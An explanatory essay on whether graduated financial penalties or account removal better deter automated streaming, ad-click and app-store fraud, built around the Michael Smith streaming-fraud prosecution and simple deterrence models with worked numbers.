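# Graduated financial penalties versus removal as deterrents for automated abuse

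## How automated abuse earns money and what a sanction can take away

Automated abuse is the use of software to fake the clicks, installs, reviews or plays that an online platform uses to decide payments or rankings. Music streaming services, advertising networks and app stores all face it because they give out money, or visibility that leads to money, according to counts that software can inflate. A platform can withhold earnings, take them back or charge a penalty on top. It can also delete the content and close the account. Which of these deters better depends a good deal on how the abuse pays. Court papers show in unusual detail how it earned money for Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina who ran bots on streaming services from 2017 to 2024.

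### The Smith case

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how Smith used automated accounts to collect royalties on songs he owned. He bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to open thousands of listener accounts under invented names, and used software on rented cloud computers to keep those accounts playing his songs on services including Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts running. Each play earned a royalty, often less than a cent.

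In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of the scheme's earnings. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots on each, and each of the 1,040 bots could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent a play, he would collect $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors quoted these figures, which are Smith's projections rather than a count of what the services paid him. They look roughly right for the early years, since he told his partners in June 2019 that the scheme was earning about $110,000 a month, and he had projected $99,216. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the bots produced 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023, about four times the rate he projected in 2017.

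Smith kept running short of songs, because he needed tens of thousands of them so that a billion plays might pass unnoticed. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. From 2018 he got his songs from the chief executive of an AI music company, who sent thousands of machine-made tracks a week. Their contract was for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, and Smith paid $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. He gave the files random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and random artist names, such as "Calm Baseball". Each track was a separate attempt, meaning a unit of abuse that can earn or fail by itself, so losing one to a fraud filter cost him very little when he had thousands more.

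The companies Smith dealt with caught him several times. In March 2018 a distributor, one of the firms that deliver musicians' recordings to streaming services, warned him about a suspicious song. That October the same distributor told him it planned to pull all his releases from every store. In March 2019 a streaming service reported him to a different distributor, and Smith wrote to the service complaining that it had withheld his money and demanding his music back. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that collects certain songwriters' royalties from streaming services in the US, stopped paying him. He denied everything each time, and in March 2023, the month the Collective confronted him, he assured another distributor that he would not fake plays. Smith had faced both withheld earnings and removal years before anyone charged him with a crime, and he carried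 on. But each company closed only its own channel and left the others open, so his case does not show that neither sanction works.

Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment had put the royalties at more than $10 million. The Music Network reported that Smith agreed to forfeit a smaller sum, $8,091,843.64, which is the source of the "$8 million" in most accounts of the case.

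Both sides at the sentencing argued about deterrence. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that prosecutors wanted closer to four years and the defence wanted no prison at all. Smith's lawyers said that the "enormous media attention" around his conviction already deterred other scammers, and that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed both points. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry coalition, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" made people more likely to try this kind of fraud. That is at least consistent with Smith's record, since he dismissed five years of warnings from companies that could not jail him. But both arguments depend on what would-be fraudsters believe, and there have been very few convictions to learn from. Cooke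 calls Smith's the first in the US. Music Business Worldwide points to an earlier one in Denmark, where a man received 18 months in March 2024 for using bots on 689 tracks, but that sentence came too late to deter Smith.

### Where the money comes from

The defence's claim that no artist suffered is hard to reconcile with how streaming pays. A streaming service normally sets aside a percentage of its revenue as a pool and divides it according to each rights holder's share of all plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. (Recordings and songwriting have separate pools that work alike.) Suppose a month's pool is $1 million and people play 199 million songs. Each play is worth about 0.503 cents. Now an operator, the person or firm that runs the bots and receives the money, adds 1 million fake plays. The operator takes one two-hundredth of the pool, $5,000, and the value of each real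 play drops to 0.5 cents. The service still pays out $1 million. A musician with 100,000 real plays loses about $2.50 and will almost certainly never notice, which may be why the defence made this argument.

The operator seldom deals with the service directly. Recording royalties pass through record companies and distributors, and songwriting royalties pass through rights organisations such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective. These intermediaries contract with the operator and often hold the operator's money for a while.

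Advertising networks pay by the event instead. An advertiser pays the network for each click on an ad, or for every thousand views, and the network passes a share to the publisher, who owns the website or app where the ad appeared. An operator who sets up as a publisher can use bots to click the ads. If the advertiser pays $1 a click and the network keeps 30 cents, a thousand fake clicks cost the advertiser $1,000, of which the operator gets $700 and the network $300. The advertiser has paid for customers who do not exist, but other publishers' rates are not cut as honest musicians' are. The network earns more until somebody spots the fraud and asks for a refund. There can also be more intermediaries than in music. An agency may spend the advertiser's budget, and resellers may bundle the ad space of many small sites, so that the network has no contract with the operator.

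App stores don't pay developers for most of what bots fake, such as installs of free apps and five-star reviews. Fake installs and reviews raise an app's rank, which brings in real people who spend money or look at ads. Operators can also earn money from bots more directly. Developers who advertise their apps often pay a bounty for each install to whoever sent the new user, and an operator posing as an advertising partner can collect that bounty on bots. An operator can also make fake purchases inside its own app, typically with someone else's payment details, and the store then passes on the price minus its commission unless the real cardholder complains first. The usual intermediaries are ad networks and firms that sell installs or reviews in bulk. When the operator's aim is a higher rank, the store has no fake earnings to withhold, so it has to correct the ranking or remove the app.

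### What a sanction takes

Demonetisation means paying nothing for activity that the platform judges fake. The operator keeps the account and whatever its undetected traffic earned. A clawback takes back money that the platform has already credited or paid. If the money is still in the account, the platform can deduct it, but if the operator has withdrawn it, the platform has to collect a debt. Either way, the aim is to return the operator's earnings to zero.

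A graduated penalty is a charge beyond the lost earnings, and it rises with the size, certainty or repetition of the abuse. Apple Music and Spotify both charge penalties for fake plays. Removal means deleting the content or closing the account, temporarily or permanently, and a ban permanently removes the account holder. Removal stops future earnings but doesn't recover past ones unless the platform also claws them back, which it usually can.

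In these terms, the forfeiture in the Smith case was a very large clawback collected by a court. A fine on top of it would have been the counterpart of a graduated penalty, but The Music Network reports a maximum fine of $250,000 for the charge, about 3% of the forfeited sum. Beyond his takings, nearly all that Smith stood to lose was time in prison, which platforms cannot impose.

### Becker's model

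The standard way to compare such sanctions comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders weigh risks and benefits like anyone else. They commit an offence if its expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. An authority can therefore discourage offences by catching more people or by punishing them more harshly, and can to some extent substitute one for the other. Larger fines are attractive because they cost almost nothing to announce, while catching people is expensive.

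For automated abuse the idea fits on one line. Let G be the gain from an attempt that succeeds, c the cost of making the attempt, S the penalty that the platform actually collects, and p the detection probability, which is the chance that the platform catches the attempt in time for the sanction to apply. Then

expected profit = (1 − p)G − pS − c

An attempt gets through with probability 1 − p and earns G. Otherwise, the operator loses the gain and pays S. The operator spends c in both cases. Smith put more than $1.3 million of his royalties into debit cards for the bots' subscriptions and other costs of the scheme, and handing over his revenue does not bring that money back. Another attempt is worth making as long as the expected profit, (1 − p)G − pS − c, is above zero.

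Suppose a fake track costs $2 to produce and play, and earns $10 if nobody notices. The platform catches 40% of such tracks. If it only withholds their earnings, S is zero and the operator expects 0.6 × $10 − $2 = $4 per track. A $5 penalty on each track caught reduces this to $2, and a $10 penalty reduces it to zero. Without a penalty, the platform would have to catch 80% of the tracks to reduce the expected profit to zero, and the less a track costs, the higher that share has to be. In this example, a $10 penalty reduces expected profit as much as doubling the detection rate would, which is the core of the economic case for fines.

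S includes only the penalties that the platform collects. If the platform bills $10 per detected track but only one operator in four pays, S averages $2.50 and the expected profit rises back to $3. For an operator who knows in advance that they will not pay, S is zero, whatever the listed penalty.

In this version of the model, raising detection also reduces expected profit more than raising the penalty by the same percentage. With a $5 penalty and 40% detection, the expected profit is $2. Raising the penalty by a tenth, to $5.50, reduces that profit by 20 cents. Raising detection by a tenth, to 44%, reduces it by 60 cents, because each extra catch removes the $10 gain as well as triggering the penalty. In Becker's model, an offender who is caught keeps the proceeds and pays a fine, so the two changes would have equal effect on someone indifferent to risk. Platforms can often withhold the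 proceeds too, provided they catch the abuse before they pay out.

The formula ignores attitudes to risk, which Becker's model includes. That omission is probably reasonable for an operator who makes thousands of small attempts, whose luck averages out, unlike a burglar's. It is less reasonable when one detection exposes all the rest, for instance when the tracks share a bank account. Operators also act on what they believe p to be, and the dispute at Smith's sentencing over media attention and "perceived" risk was essentially about that belief.

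The effect of removal also depends on the re-entry cost k, which is what a banned operator must spend to return under a new identity. Closing an account costs the operator the profit it would still have made, but if the operator can return, the loss cannot be much more than k. If an account would have earned another $500 and a replacement costs $20, the ban works like a $20 penalty plus whatever the operator fails to earn while setting up again. If the operator cannot return, it works like a $500 penalty. Removal has an advantage over a fine that goes unpaid, because the platform does not have to collect money from the operator.

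### The Copyright Office inquiry

On 7 October 2026, the day after Smith's sentencing, the US Copyright Office published a notice of inquiry into streaming fraud. The inquiry gathers information that Congress requested and is not binding. In *Music Streaming Fraud*, the page that introduces the notice, the Office asks how common the practice is, what contributes to it, how well existing methods deter it, and what "voluntary, statutory, or regulatory solutions" are possible. Houghton (2026), in *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*, reports that the possible solutions include legal means to claw back stolen royalties and ban offenders permanently. The Office first set a comment deadline of 23 November, then announced an extension on 5 November.

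According to The Trichordist's *2027 Mechanical Royalty Rate Rises to 13.6 Cents*, the Artist Rights Institute, an advocacy group, argued in its comment that the payment system gives services no economic incentive to police their networks, because they do not owe a fixed rate per play. The group has its own reasons to want fixed rates, but the example above gives its argument some support, since the million fake plays changed how the pool was divided without adding to the service's royalty bill.

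## The case for removal

Permanent bans are among the remedies the Copyright Office is asking about. They are already the usual response to serious fraud at the two big app stores and Google's ad network, whose operators are the main defenders of removal. Some of their arguments are stronger than others.

The best argument for removal is probably that it stops the harm at once, including harm the platform has not noticed. Suppose an ad network recognises 40% of a publisher's fake clicks. If it refuses to pay for those but leaves the account open, advertisers go on paying for the other 60%. If it treats the clicks it recognised as evidence about the publisher and closes the account, it stops all of them. Google gives publishers a similar reason for closing their accounts over "invalid traffic", its term for clicks and views that don't come from genuine interest. It says it may disable an account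 "to protect our advertisers' interests".

A platform can also impose a ban without collecting money from the abuser. It can close an account even if the owner has withdrawn all the funds and registered under a false name.

Another argument for removal is that an operator who cannot come back has no way to budget for a ban, as they could for a fine. If each detected track costs $10, the operator can plan for that expense and carry on while the scheme remains profitable, whereas closing the account ends the business. The argument does not hold for an operator who can return, because a new identity is a business expense too, much as email addresses bought in bulk were for Smith.

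Finally, users can take a ban to mean that the conduct is forbidden, whereas a fixed charge can look like the price of doing it. Apple's App Store rules, the *App Review Guidelines*, warn that manipulative or "other fraudulent conduct will lead to your removal" from the developer programme. Such a warning may well matter to a musician tempted by a promotion service, but less to someone running a thousand bots, who already knows the conduct is forbidden. Spotify's *All you need to know about artificial streaming* warns about firms that promise streams for a fee and then use bots, and some of their customers plausibly don't know what they are buying.

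### Incapacitation and deterrence

A ban can reduce abuse by leaving the abuser unable to act, which criminologists call incapacitation. The threat of a ban can also deter people from trying. Incapacitation works even on people who ignore threats or have never read the rules, but only on those the platform has caught, and only for as long as they stay out. Deterrence can reach people the platform would never have caught, if they know about the bans, believe they will be enforced and have something to lose.

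A ban incapacitates an operator only until they set up another account. If accounts last two months on average and a replacement takes a week to set up, the operator is out of action for about one week in ten. An operator with a spare account ready loses no time. Smith's distributor told him in 2018 that it planned to pull all his releases, and he was still collecting royalties through other companies in 2023.

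The distinction between incapacitation and deterrence also affects how to interpret a count of bans. Each ban incapacitates someone whom the threat of a ban failed to deter, so a platform that deterred everyone would have no bans to report.

### App stores

Google's *Enforcement Process* describes increasingly severe sanctions for Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, but no fines. The mildest is rejection, where Google declines to publish a new app or an update without affecting the developer's standing. Removal takes a published app out of the store until the developer submits a version that follows the rules. Repeated removals can lead to suspension, which lasts unless the developer wins an appeal and counts as a strike against the account. Google can terminate an account after several strikes. It can also make an app harder to find, or take down a developer's whole catalogue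 until the developer fixes the problem. Google invites some developers into a programme that can cancel a strike.

Google can skip most of this process for fraud, which it lists alongside malware as a serious violation that results in termination. A terminated developer loses all their apps, along with the apps' users, statistics and ratings, and can appeal once. Google also terminates related accounts and any new account the developer tries to open, and it keeps the registration fee.

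Apple has fewer steps before removal. Its licence agreement gives developers 30 days to fix most breaches, but lets Apple end the agreement immediately over a fraudulent or dishonest act, such as faking reviews or payment fraud. Under the guidelines, a removed developer can send Apple a written plan of improvements, and Apple may restore the account after confirming the changes.

Apple also acts on links between accounts. In *Pending Termination Notice after 11 years of clean development*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes getting a notice because Apple had associated the account with terminated or fraudulent ones. The developer denies any fraud, and Apple's side is not public.

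Apple also uses milder measures against fake reviews and rankings. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025 and kept about 11,500 apps off its charts and about 7,800 more out of search results. These measures take away the ratings and visibility the bots were meant to produce, and Apple does not have to prove who hired the bots.

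### Google's ad network

AdSense, the Google service that pays publishers for showing ads, can remove publishers temporarily or permanently. Google's *Account suspended for invalid traffic or policy reasons* describes the temporary removal, in which Google stops showing ads on a publisher's sites for a set period and holds payments to give the publisher time to find and block the source of the bad traffic. Publishers cannot appeal the suspension. When it ends, Google turns the ads back on and monitors the account, and it may close the account permanently if the invalid traffic continues.

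Publishers can appeal against a closure. Those who lose are not allowed to rejoin AdSense or open a new account, and Google may close related accounts without explaining the connection. Google's *My AdSense for YouTube account was disabled for invalid traffic* sets the same terms for people who earn ad money from videos. Closure starts a 30-day hold on payment while Google works out how much of the balance was invalid. The publisher may get the rest, and Google refunds advertisers where it can. Because Google can withhold unpaid earnings as well as remove the publisher, the penalty is considerably stronger than a ban alone.

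### Streaming services

A streaming service often has no contract with the operator, so it removes what it can: a track, a catalogue or the distributor that delivered them. Spotify pays no royalties for fake streams and leaves them out of its public counts. In worse cases it takes the song off its playlists, and it removes tracks that seem to exist mainly to collect fake streams. It leaves the distributor to deal with the operator's account, and the distributor may warn the user, charge a fee, suspend the user or take the music down.

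Two small distributors, Random Sounds and Gallery Vision, ban the recording more firmly than the person. Random Sounds automatically takes the releases down from every platform and blocks their identifying codes and audio fingerprints, but locking the user's account is optional. Gallery Vision likewise refuses to distribute a removed track again. Losing a recording is a real loss to a musician with one album, but it would have meant almost nothing to Smith, who could keep supplying new tracks.

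Besides financial penalties, Apple Music can cancel user accounts, remove content and terminate agreements with distributors, Billboard reported in 2023. Apple Music would find it hard to terminate its agreement with a large distributor, because that would also take the music of all the distributor's honest clients off the service.

From 9 December 2026, TIDAL, a smaller service, will ban songs made entirely by AI, which had reached more than 43% of uploads. It will delete 29 million tracks according to Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, or roughly 27 million according to Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*. The ban is a rule about content rather than a sanction for fraud, since TIDAL is not accusing the owners of faking plays. But if TIDAL can recognise such songs reliably, the ban will cut off the cheap supply that allowed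 Smith to spread his plays so thinly. People who make AI music honestly will also lose their place on the service.

### What the yearly figures can show

The app stores and Google's advertising business publish yearly counts of the accounts they remove.

| Action | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play banned developer accounts | 158,000 | 80,000 |
| Google Play blocked apps before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
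| Apple terminated developer accounts | 146,000 | 193,000 |
| Apple rejected developer enrolments | 139,000 | 138,000 |
| Google suspended advertiser accounts | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Google acted against publisher sites | 220,000 | 245,000 |

None of these rows isolates automated abuse. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* attributes 192,702 of its 193,035 terminations to the fraud clause in its agreement, but that clause covers misleading customers as well as faking reviews. The advertiser accounts don't capture the click fraud described earlier, which comes from publishers. For publisher sites, Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* breaks down violations by page content, such as sexual material or gambling, and does not count closures for invalid traffic.

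Google nevertheless said in its review of 2025 that the Play figures demonstrate that its protections "are discouraging bad actors" from publishing malicious apps. Bans have fallen sharply. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* puts the number in 2023 at 333,000, more than four times the 2025 figure. Apple's terminations meanwhile rose by about a third from the 2024 total given in Apple (2025), and Apple presented the new total as decisive action against malicious developers. Both companies treated their numbers as signs of success, even though the numbers moved in opposite directions.

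The number of bans depends on how many identities abusers try to register, how many of those the platform stops at registration, and how many of the rest it later catches. Suppose abusers try to register 400,000 identities in a year. Screening stops 20% of them, and the platform later catches half of the remaining 320,000, so it reports 160,000 bans. The next year it reports 80,000. Abusers might have tried to register only 200,000 identities, as could happen if bans deterred them. But screening might instead have improved to stop 60%, or detection might have weakened to catch only a quarter of the identities that got through. Any one of these changes would produce the same total, but the last would leave 240,000 abusive identities on the platform, up from 160,000 the year before.

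Between 2023 and 2024, Google Play's bans fell by more than half while the number of apps it blocked rose slightly, from 2.28 million to 2.36 million. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the number of bans rises and falls with the number of attempts. In 2025 both numbers fell, which fits deterrence better, although Google also credits developer identity verification and pre-review checks, which work partly by screening. At Apple, rejected enrolments hardly changed as terminations rose, so there is no sign that more bans led fewer people to try.

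Google's advertising figures are a clearer warning that fewer bans may not mean fewer bad ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Suspended 200% More Advertisers (39.2M) & Removed 5.5 Billion Ads* (2025) reports that advertiser suspensions tripled in 2024, from 12.7 million to 39.2 million. They then fell by 36% in 2025, while the number of ads Google blocked rose by 63%. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* connects this with a move towards judging individual ads, and Google says it also cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. Fewer mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because nearly half of the 2024 suspensions would need to have been wrong.

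Spotify's numbers are even harder to use. *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the service has removed more than 75 million spam tracks, and has excluded more than 50 million from its recommendations in the past year. The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* gave the same 75 million figure a year earlier, so the count may not be new. A count of tracks also doesn't show how many operators uploaded them.

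A platform could learn more by checking a random sample of live accounts each year and publishing the share that are abusive. If both bans and that share fell, weaker detection would be an unlikely explanation for the drop in bans.

### When a ban deters

Whether a ban should deter a particular operator is easier to work out. Suppose an identity earns g dollars a month after running costs, and each month the platform has a chance h of detecting and banning it. Assume for now that the operator keeps the money from every month up to and including the last. The identity earns g in its first month, survives to earn g in the second with probability 1 − h, in the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on:

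expected earnings = g + (1 − h)g + (1 − h)²g + … = g/h

At $30 a month and a detection chance of one half, this is $30 + $15 + $7.50 and so on, which adds up to $60. A replacement identity is worth buying at any price below that, so the ban deters only if the re-entry cost k is more than $60. An operator who also has a lawful business on the platform stands to lose that too. If its value is L, the ban deters when

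k + L > g/h

Looking at a single month gives the same condition. Another month of abuse earns g and carries a chance h of losing k + L, so the abuse stops being worthwhile once h(k + L) exceeds g.

For an established firm, L is usually far larger than k. If a developer's honest apps make $2,000 a month and should go on doing so for three years, a permanent ban would cost it about $72,000, ignoring interest. Even if the store had only a 1% chance of noticing each month, fake installs would have to bring in more than $720 a month to justify the risk. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs* reports that, according to Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's App Review team, when Apple flags one app for fraud it removes all the developer's apps, ends the account without warning and holds on to the payouts. He was complaining about mistakes,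 in which an innocent firm stands to lose as much as a guilty one would.

A throwaway account has no honest customers, so L is zero and the deterrent effect of removal depends entirely on k. Fake accounts can be cheap. If a replacement costs $20, the operator in the first example makes a $40 profit on each identity. Better detection alone cannot fix this, because even if the platform caught every identity in its first month, the operator would still earn $30 from each $20 account.

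Withholding the final month's money lowers expected earnings from g/h to g/h − g, which in the example is a drop from $60 to $30. With a $20 replacement cost, the ban now deters once the monthly chance of detection is above 60%. That rate is still hard to reach, but it is possible, which is why the payment hold at AdSense matters so much.

Banning linked accounts together can also make removal a stronger deterrent. Suppose an operator runs ten accounts, each earning $30 a month and facing an independent 10% chance of detection each month. If the platform bans only the accounts it detects, each lasts ten months on average, and together they earn an expected $3,000. If it closes all ten whenever it detects one, the chance of losing everything in a given month is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and expected earnings fall to about $460. This requires the platform to recognise the links, which the operator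 has a strong incentive to hide.

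## The case for graduated financial penalties

A ban hurts an established developer badly and the owner of a throwaway account hardly at all, and the platform has little control over how much it hurts either of them. With a financial penalty, the platform chooses the size. It can charge little for a small offence and more for a large or repeated one, and reduce the penalty when the evidence is weak. Supporters also point out that without a charge, people who buy fake plays risk very little. If the platform notices, they lose royalties they were not entitled to, and perhaps a track they can replace.

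### A reason not to do worse

Someone who has decided to break a rule can still choose how badly to break it. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), the economist George Stigler argued that penalties should leave such a person a reason to hold back. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, Stigler wrote, "he had just as well take $5,000". He used the term marginal deterrence for the way heavier penalties for worse offences discourage people who will offend anyway from committing the worse ones.

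The argument applies to bans. Suppose a developer has decided to buy fake installs and expects the store to close the account if it notices. The ban is the same for 1,000 installs as for 100,000. If the store instead charged 50 cents per fake install, a developer who was caught would owe $49,500 more for the larger order than for the smaller one.

Bans do discourage bigger fraud in one way, because it is usually easier to notice. Smith kept the plays on each song low to avoid being noticed. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, make the same point about kidnapping: police can deter kidnappers from killing their victims by searching harder for those who do. So the thief example probably overstates the weakness of bans. It fits best where an operator can expand without becoming more visible, for instance by adding tracks rather than plays per track.

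Marginal deterrence can also weaken deterrence of small offences, because an authority may have to set their penalties too low to deter enough people in order to leave room for harsher penalties on large ones. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, conclude that authorities should leave some very minor offences unpunished. That seems sensible for a musician with 50 suspicious plays, but much less so for an operator whose business consists of minor offences, with 100,000 tracks earning a dollar each, unless the platform can tell that the tracks belong to the same operator.

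Polinsky and Shavell describe a rule that avoids much of this difficulty by setting the charge at the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose each fake play takes half a cent from other musicians and the service catches one in four. It should then take two cents for each play it catches, the half-cent royalty plus a penalty of one and a half cents. On average the operator pays half a cent per fake play, so ten times as many plays cost ten times as much. Applying the rule requires an estimate of how much fraud the service misses, which is the hardest number to get.

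### Acting on doubtful evidence

Suppose a store is 70% sure that the developer in the earlier example, whose honest apps should earn $72,000 over three years, bought fake installs. If the store closes the account, there is a 30% chance that it ruins an innocent business, for an expected loss of $21,600. If it instead withholds $500 of suspicious earnings and charges another $50, the expected loss is $165, and the store can easily return the money after an appeal. Meta has applied similar reasoning to advertising by charging suspected scammers higher prices.

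A platform can also start with a low charge and raise it as evidence accumulates. Stigler compared setting a penalty to the statistical problem of estimating a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. A first offence may be close to an accident, and the estimate improves the longer the authority watches the person.

Repeated flags can quickly raise the probability that an account belongs to an operator. Suppose operators own 10% of the accounts that a service examines, and each month its test flags 90% of operators and 5% of honest musicians. The probability is about 67% after one flag and 97% after two. But the second figure assumes that the test's mistakes are independent from month to month, and they may not be. EmuBands, in *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines*, describes cases in which bot-driven playlists picked up songs without the musicians' knowledge.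 A song that stays on such a playlist could trigger a flag every month, and under a scale that rises with repetition, the musician's penalty would increase each time.

Fining people on weak evidence can also reduce deterrence, since people gain less by staying honest if they may be fined anyway. Suppose a platform examines half of all accounts and fines cheats $100. If it makes no mistakes, cheating raises a person's expected fine by $50. Now suppose it misses 20% of the cheats it examines and fines 10% of the honest users it examines. A cheat's expected fine is then $40 and an honest user's is $5, so cheating raises the expected fine by only $35.

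Raising the fine to about $143 would restore the $50 difference, but it would also raise the honest user's expected bill to about $7. Polinsky and Shavell note that when people dislike risk, mistakes can instead justify a substantially lower fine, because honest people usually far outnumber offenders. This reasoning supports fining on doubtful evidence only if the fines are modest, and modest fines deter abuse only if the detection rate is high.

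A financial penalty is also easy to reduce for people who confess. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender who faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine expects to pay $100. If the authority charges $99 to those who confess, confessing saves the offender $1 on average, and the rule deters almost as much as before. A musician who discovers that a promotion service used bots could report it in return for a similarly reduced penalty. The nearest equivalent for a ban is to shorten it to a temporary suspension.

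### Returning the money

Apart from deterrence, Apple's main argument for its penalties is that the money goes to honest musicians. RouteNote, a music distributor, reports that Apple Music puts the royalties from fake plays back into the shared pool. Oliver Schusser, who oversees Apple Music, has said that higher penalties return money to the system for those who aren't cheating.

In the earlier pool example, the $5,000 that went to the operator cost a musician with 100,000 real plays about $2.50. If the service catches all the fake plays before paying out, it restores that $2.50 by not counting them. A 50% penalty would add $2,500 to the pool, of which the musician would get about $1.25. Most of the restitution therefore comes from demonetisation, which a service can also combine with a ban.

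Ad networks return money as part of ordinary billing. If a network recognises a fake click in time, it leaves the click off the advertiser's bill. If it finds out later, it credits the advertiser's account and debits the publisher's. In the earlier example of a thousand fake clicks at $1 each, a full correction gives the advertiser a $1,000 credit, takes $700 from the publisher and costs the network its $300 commission.

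These debits are useful partly because they require little proof. The network only has to judge that the clicks were not genuine, not who sent them, and it can correct ten clicks as easily as ten thousand. But a debit for the exact amount only takes back the money and adds no penalty. If the network catches 90% of the thousand clicks, the publisher still keeps $70. An operator whose bots cost less than that still makes a profit, and if the clicks cost nothing, the operator profits at any detection rate below 100%.

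### Apple Music's percentage charge

Apple Music withholds the royalties from fake plays and also charges a penalty, which Schusser described to *The Hollywood Reporter* in early 2026. When Apple introduced the penalty in 2022, it was 5% to 25% of the royalties that the fake plays would have earned, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming*. Apple has since doubled it to between 10% and 50%. Someone whose fake plays would have earned $1 million now gets none of that money and owes up to $500,000.

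Let f be the rate of this surcharge. The penalty S in the earlier formula is then fG, where G is the gain from an attempt that succeeds. Leaving out the operator's costs for now,

expected profit = (1 − p)G − pfG = G[1 − p(1 + f)]

Fraud stops paying when

p > 1/(1 + f)

At Apple's original minimum penalty of 5%, the service would have to catch 95% of fake plays, measured by their value. Doubling the minimum to 10% lowered that threshold only to 91%. Doubling the maximum from 25% to 50% produced a larger drop, from 80% to 67%.

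The operator's costs make deterrence easier. If an attempt costs c, the condition becomes

p > (1 − c/G)/(1 + f)

The fake track in the earlier example costs $2 and earns $10. Deterring it requires a detection rate of 80% without a surcharge, 73% with a 10% surcharge and 53% with a 50% surcharge. Apple's maximum surcharge on this track would be $5, the same penalty that was too small to deter at 40% detection.

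By the same calculation, a surcharge f deters fraud that costs nothing only if it exceeds 1/p − 1, where p is the share of fake plays the service catches. A service that catches half of all fake plays needs a surcharge above 100%, one that catches a quarter needs more than 300%, and one that catches a tenth needs more than 900%. A surcharge below 100% can deter costless fraud only if the service catches more than half of it.

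Apple may well catch more than half of fake plays. A Journal of Musical Things' *Apple Music is cracking down on streaming fraud* quotes Schusser as saying that Apple's systems "check and validate every single play". But a system can check every play and still miss fake ones, and Apple's count includes only the ones it caught. A 10% surcharge is enough to deter fraud if Apple catches 95% of fake plays, but if it catches 40%, the current scale mostly reduces the profit of people who will continue anyway.

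Operators cannot reduce a percentage charge by rearranging their plays among tracks. At a given rate, an operator owes the same on $99,216 of detected royalties whether the plays were on 100 tracks or 100,000. A scale that rises with the size of the fraud is easier to game. If Apple applied the higher rates only to accounts with many fake plays, an operator could divide the plays among many small accounts and pay 10% instead of 50%. The detection rate needed to deter that operator would go back up from 67% to 91%.

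### Spotify's charge per track

Since April 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors €10 a month for each track with very high levels of fake listening, regardless of how much the track earned. Distributors generally pass the charge on. TuneCore, a large distributor, tells its users that five tracks in one monthly report cost €50, and that a track that appears again the next month costs another €10. The charge is therefore graduated by the number of tracks and months, but not by the number of plays.

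The fee usually accompanies other sanctions. TuneCore removes tracks with high percentages of fake plays from every service and does not let users upload them again. FUGA, another distributor, requires clients to look for suspicious playlists and review their recent promotion. Clients may leave a track up, though FUGA warns that they may be charged again. They must take it down if they confirm that illegitimate promotion caused the fake plays.

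A flat fee has the greatest effect on fraud that an operator spreads thinly. Smith projected 661,440 plays a day, worth $99,216 a month. Spread over 100,000 tracks, they come to about 6.6 plays per track per day, and each track earns about 99 cents a month. If F is the fee and an operator actually pays it, fraud stops paying when

p > G/(G + F)

If G is 99 cents and F is $10.82 (the value of €10 when Spotify announced the fee), the required detection rate is about 8.4%. If F were $10, the rate would be 9%. The $10.82 fee amounts to a surcharge of nearly 1,100% on a track with a G of 99 cents.

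The next table divides the same $99,216 among different numbers of tracks. It excludes the cost of making and playing them and assumes the operator pays every charge.

| Tracks | Monthly royalties per track | Detection needed with €10 fee | Detection needed with 10% surcharge | Detection needed with 50% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $992 | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 1,000 | $99 | 90% | 91% | 67% |
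| 10,000 | $9.92 | 48% | 91% | 67% |
| 100,000 | $0.99 | 8% | 91% | 67% |

The fee hardly matters on 100 tracks, but on 100,000 it would be ruinous even at modest rates of detection. If Spotify caught one in ten of those 100,000 tracks in a month, it would withhold about $9,900 in royalties and bill about $108,200 in fees, which is more than all the tracks together could earn.

A flat fee complements detection. It gives an operator who spreads plays to avoid attention, as Smith did, a reason to concentrate them again, which would make the fraud easier to spot. A service that charged both a fee and a percentage could use the fee to deter thinly spread fraud and the percentage to deter large frauds on a few tracks.

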